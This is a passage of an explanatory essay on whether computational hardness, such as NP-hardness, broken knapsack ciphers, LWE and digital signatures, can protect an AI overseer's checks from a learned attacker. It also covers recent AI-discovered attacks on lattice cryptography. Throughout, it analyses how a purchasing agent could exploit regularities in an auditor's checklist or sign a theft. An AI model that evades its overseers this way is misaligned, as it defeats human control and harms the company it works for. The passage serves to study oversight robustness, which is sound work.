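- If randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no efficient learner succeeds with only about log n examples.

With 1,000 variables and constant factors ignored, this is the difference between about 1,000 examples and about 10. Blanc and colleagues also derived a sharper version from a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the sharper version is no longer supported, but the version above doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

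NP-hardness can limit what a learner does with very little data. It offers an overseer little protection, because an attacker that trains on thousands of verdicts may have enough examples. The lower bound also applies only to learners that must succeed for every formula, so it doesn't show that the auditors' usual formulas are hard to learn.

### A cipher with special instances

Cryptography offers a direct test of NP-hardness as a defence. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher that used the subset-sum problem, a version of the knapsack problem. The task is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is NP-hard in general.

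Finding numbers in a list that add up to a target is easy, however, if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 1, 3, 5, 11, 21. To make 17, we must leave out 21 because it is too big, and include 11 because the smaller numbers add up to only 9. The remaining 6 requires 5, and then 1.

Suppose the company wants to receive secret messages of five bits:

1. It keeps the easy list private. It multiplies each number by 18, divides by 47 and publishes the remainders: 18, 7, 43, 10, 2.
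2. To send 10110, a supplier adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and sends the total, 71.
3. The company multiplies 71 by 34, which undoes the multiplication by 18. The remainder after dividing by 47 is 17.
4. It solves the easy problem. Since 17 = 1 + 5 + 11, the message is 10110.

An eavesdropper sees only the total and a list that looks random. But in 1982, Shamir found an efficient way to break the basic version of the cipher. The attacker can use any multiplier and divisor that turn the published list into an easy one, not just the company's own 34 and 47. In this example, every pair whose ratio lies between 0.7223 and 0.7236 works.

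For instance, the attacker can multiply each number by 47, divide by 65 and keep the remainder. The published list becomes 1, 4, 6, 15, 29, which is also easy, and the total 71 becomes 22. Since 22 = 1 + 6 + 15, the attacker reads 10110 without learning the private list.

The attacker can find the right range because the first few private numbers have to be small compared with the divisor. The ratio must therefore lie just above some fraction with denominator 18, another with denominator 7 and a third with denominator 43. Here these are 13/18, 5/7 and 31/43, which all lie between 0.714 and 0.723. Such close groups of fractions are rare, and Shamir's method finds them quickly even for long lists.

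Subset sum is still NP-hard, but the Merkle-Hellman cipher never used its hard instances. Its designers had to start from an easy list of numbers so that the recipient could decode messages, and their disguise left traces of that list. Overseers could have the same problem. When auditors make sure that honest purchases pass a checklist, they give it a regularity that an attacker may be able to exploit.

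*Average-Case Complexity* describes an encryption scheme by Abraham Lempel that is NP-hard to break in the worst case but easy to break on average.

### Random lattice problems

In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a way to generate random instances and, unlike Merkle and Hellman, proved that they are as hard as the worst cases of another problem. That problem is to estimate the shortest distance between any two different points of a lattice, which seems to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. A lattice is the set of points reachable from a starting point by adding and subtracting whole multiples of some given arrows. In two dimensions it looks like a regular grid, possibly slanted.

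Ajtai proved that an efficient method for his random instances would give an efficient method for approximating this length in *every* lattice. In 2005, Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors (LWE), a problem that is now important in practice. An LWE instance hides a secret list of numbers s behind many equations that are slightly wrong:

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q)

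The attacker sees the random coefficients a and the result b, but not the small error e. "Mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q.

With q = 23 and the secret (3, 5), the coefficients (4, 7) give 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. An error of +1 makes it 2. The coefficients (10, 2) give 30 + 10 = 40, which leaves 17, and an error of −1 makes it 16. Gaussian elimination would recover (3, 5) from the exact remainders, 1 and 17, but it returns (1, 3) from 2 and 16.

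If the secrets are uniformly random, an attacker can't specialise in a convenient subset of them. Anyone can add a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ to each result, which turns an instance with secret s into one with secret s + t. If a method breaks just 1 per cent of secrets, an attacker can use it against any secret by trying 300 random choices of t, with about a 95 per cent chance that at least one produces a breakable secret. So either nearly all secrets are safe or none is. An auditor's checklists lack this property, so a learned attacker can exploit the auditor's habits.

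These results don't connect cryptography to NP-hardness. Regev's theorem assumes that even quantum computers can't efficiently approximate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a factor of about n^1.5, or roughly 32,000 for n = 1,000. The proofs of NP-hardness cover only much smaller factors. Above a factor of about √n, or 32 for the same n, yes-answers and no-answers both have short proofs, which suggests that the problem isn't NP-hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that every known reduction from worst-case to average-case problems in NP starts from a problem where both answers have short proofs.

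### Learned attacks on LWE

LWE is a good test for learned attackers because its examples look like ordinary training data, with a as the input and b as the label. *SALSA* (2022) introduced the first learned attack on LWE. The attack trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict b from a for one fixed secret, then recovers the secret by running statistical tests on the partly trained network.

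The attack and its successors work on small, sparse secrets, in which most entries are zero. Some designers prefer these because they speed up computing on encrypted data. But the argument about shifting secrets doesn't apply to sparse secrets, because adding a random t to one gives a secret that isn't sparse.

The table takes the limits for the first two attacks from *NoMod* (2025) and the benchmark results from *TAPAS* (2025). The last row describes ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on encryption keys that uses a structured form of LWE.

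| Attack or standard | Entries in the secret | Non-zero entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SALSA* | up to 128 | up to 4 recovered |
| SALSA PICANTE, 2023 | 350 | about 35 recovered |
| Two attacks in *TAPAS*, secrets of 0s and 1s | 1,024 | 5 or 6 recovered |
| Two attacks in *TAPAS*, secrets that also contain −1s | 1,024 | 4 or 5 recovered |
| ML-KEM, highest security level | 1,024 | about 640 on average |

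The tests used different values of q, and a smaller q makes the secret harder to find, so the drop from 35 to 6 doesn't mean that the attacks got worse. The benchmark also used secrets that its developers expected the attacks to recover.

There are about 1.6 million billion ways to place six 1s among 1,024 positions. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would finish in 18 days, so finding such a secret by exhaustive search is only slightly harder than finding a passing plan among 50 yes/no choices. A classical attack that assembles the secret from two halves with three 1s each has only about 180 million halves to consider. The learned attacks may be faster than exhaustive search, but recovering such a secret is not evidence that they can break LWE.

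The later attacks also depend on classical methods. PICANTE first runs lattice reduction, which makes most of the coefficients smaller but leaves a few large, and then trains the network on the result. The non-zero entries of the secret in the positions that stay large are called "cruel bits" because they are the hardest to recover. Earlier attacks could handle about three of them, and most secrets with ten or more non-zero entries have at least four. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) raised the limit to eight by using more training data and repeating examples. The networks still struggle to learn arithmetic with remainders, and the difficulty grows with the number of non-zero entries.

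Machine learning has been more successful against implementations of cryptography than against the underlying mathematics. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) cites a learned attack that used side channels (physical traces such as a chip's power consumption) against Kyber, the predecessor of ML-KEM. An overseer could leak information in a similar way, for example through error messages or response times, even if its mathematics is sound.

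### AI systems that discover attacks

An AI system can attack a cipher by training a network on examples or by looking for a mathematical weakness, as cryptographers do. In 2026, the second approach worked much better.

HAWK was a signature scheme proposed in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours, although the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The improved attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key for HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn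 it.

The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's lattices that nobody had noticed. As with Merkle and Hellman's cipher, the weakness was in the particular instances, and the attack doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. The model had less effect on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It made one attack 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and it still needs an impractical amount of data.

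In November, an internal Claude model found a more fundamental result about module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-KEM uses to save space and time. The result is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some problems on these lattices, including versions of LWE. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow far more slowly than exponential ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that enlarging ML-KEM's keys in certain ways would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed.

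The standards themselves are still safe from this attack. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the standards' lowest security level. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices, and three accompanying papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

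The result also shows how a worst-case to average-case reduction can become a weaker guarantee. Before November, defenders of ML-KEM pointed out that random instances of its underlying problem are as hard as the worst ones. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) had already criticised one such defence in June. If the worst instances turn out to be easier than people thought, the reduction guarantees less. Like NP-hardness, the reduction describes how difficulty grows with instance size, and it may guarantee nothing at the sizes in use.

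Confidence in a cipher comes mostly from years of failed attacks. HAWK's two years of review were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because no capable AI system had taken part. If a company proposes a new computational barrier for its overseer, it should treat its own failed attempts to break it as even weaker evidence. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each scheme quick to replace. Both precautions would also suit an overseer that relies on hardness.

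### Signing the overseer's inputs

Average-case hardness can make a classifier safer. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to build one that efficient attackers can almost never fool, although attackers with unlimited computing power often can. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can efficiently forge one. Signatures exist if one-way functions do, so the construction works in Minicrypt as well as in Cryptomania.

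It starts with an ordinary classifier that makes few mistakes on normal inputs but that small changes can fool:

1. Whoever creates an input x generates a new pair of keys and signs x. The complete input consists of x, a short signature and the public key.
2. An error-correcting code spreads the public key over many positions, so that turning it into another valid key takes more changes than the attacker may make.
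3. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it is invalid, the classifier rejects the input as tampered with. Otherwise, it passes x to the old classifier.

If an efficient attacker changes x, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't forge a new one or substitute its own key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible short signature until one fits. Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of normal inputs, and small changes can fool it on 90 per cent of them. Efficient attackers then succeed against the new classifier about 1 per cent of the time, and unlimited ones about 90 per cent.

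The theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which ruled out such protection, doesn't apply here because it requires the parts of an input to be independent, and a signature depends on the message it signs. Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always choose one of two labels. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

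They also proved a converse. If the inputs are efficient to sample and unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones, then one can efficiently generate formulas that almost always have a solution no efficient algorithm can find. A classifier can't get this kind of protection in Algorithmica or Heuristica, so P ≠ NP alone is not known to be enough.

Whether natural tasks such as recognising images can benefit is an open question. For AI oversight, the main difficulty is that a signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the message is true or the plan is good. When the purchasing agent writes a new plan, there is no earlier signature to check:

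- If the agent holds the signing key, it can sign a theft.
- If a manager signs each plan after reading it, the manager is the overseer, and the agent only has to fool the manager.
- If a program signs every plan that passes the checklist, the signature adds nothing to the checklist.

The construction also assumes that the attacker starts from an honest input and may change only a little of it. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that writes the whole plan.

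Cryptography can also help the attacker by hiding a flaw in a model so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

Signatures are still useful for the evidence that a judgement relies on. Suppliers can sign their invoices, banks can confirm account details, and a test server can sign its results before the agent sees them. The agent then can't invent an invoice or alter an account number without breaking the signature scheme, stealing a key or corrupting someone who holds one. An agent that may cite only signed documents is closer to the persuader in Wojtowicz's model, who can mislead only by leaving things out. The reviewer can respond by asking for the rest of the file.
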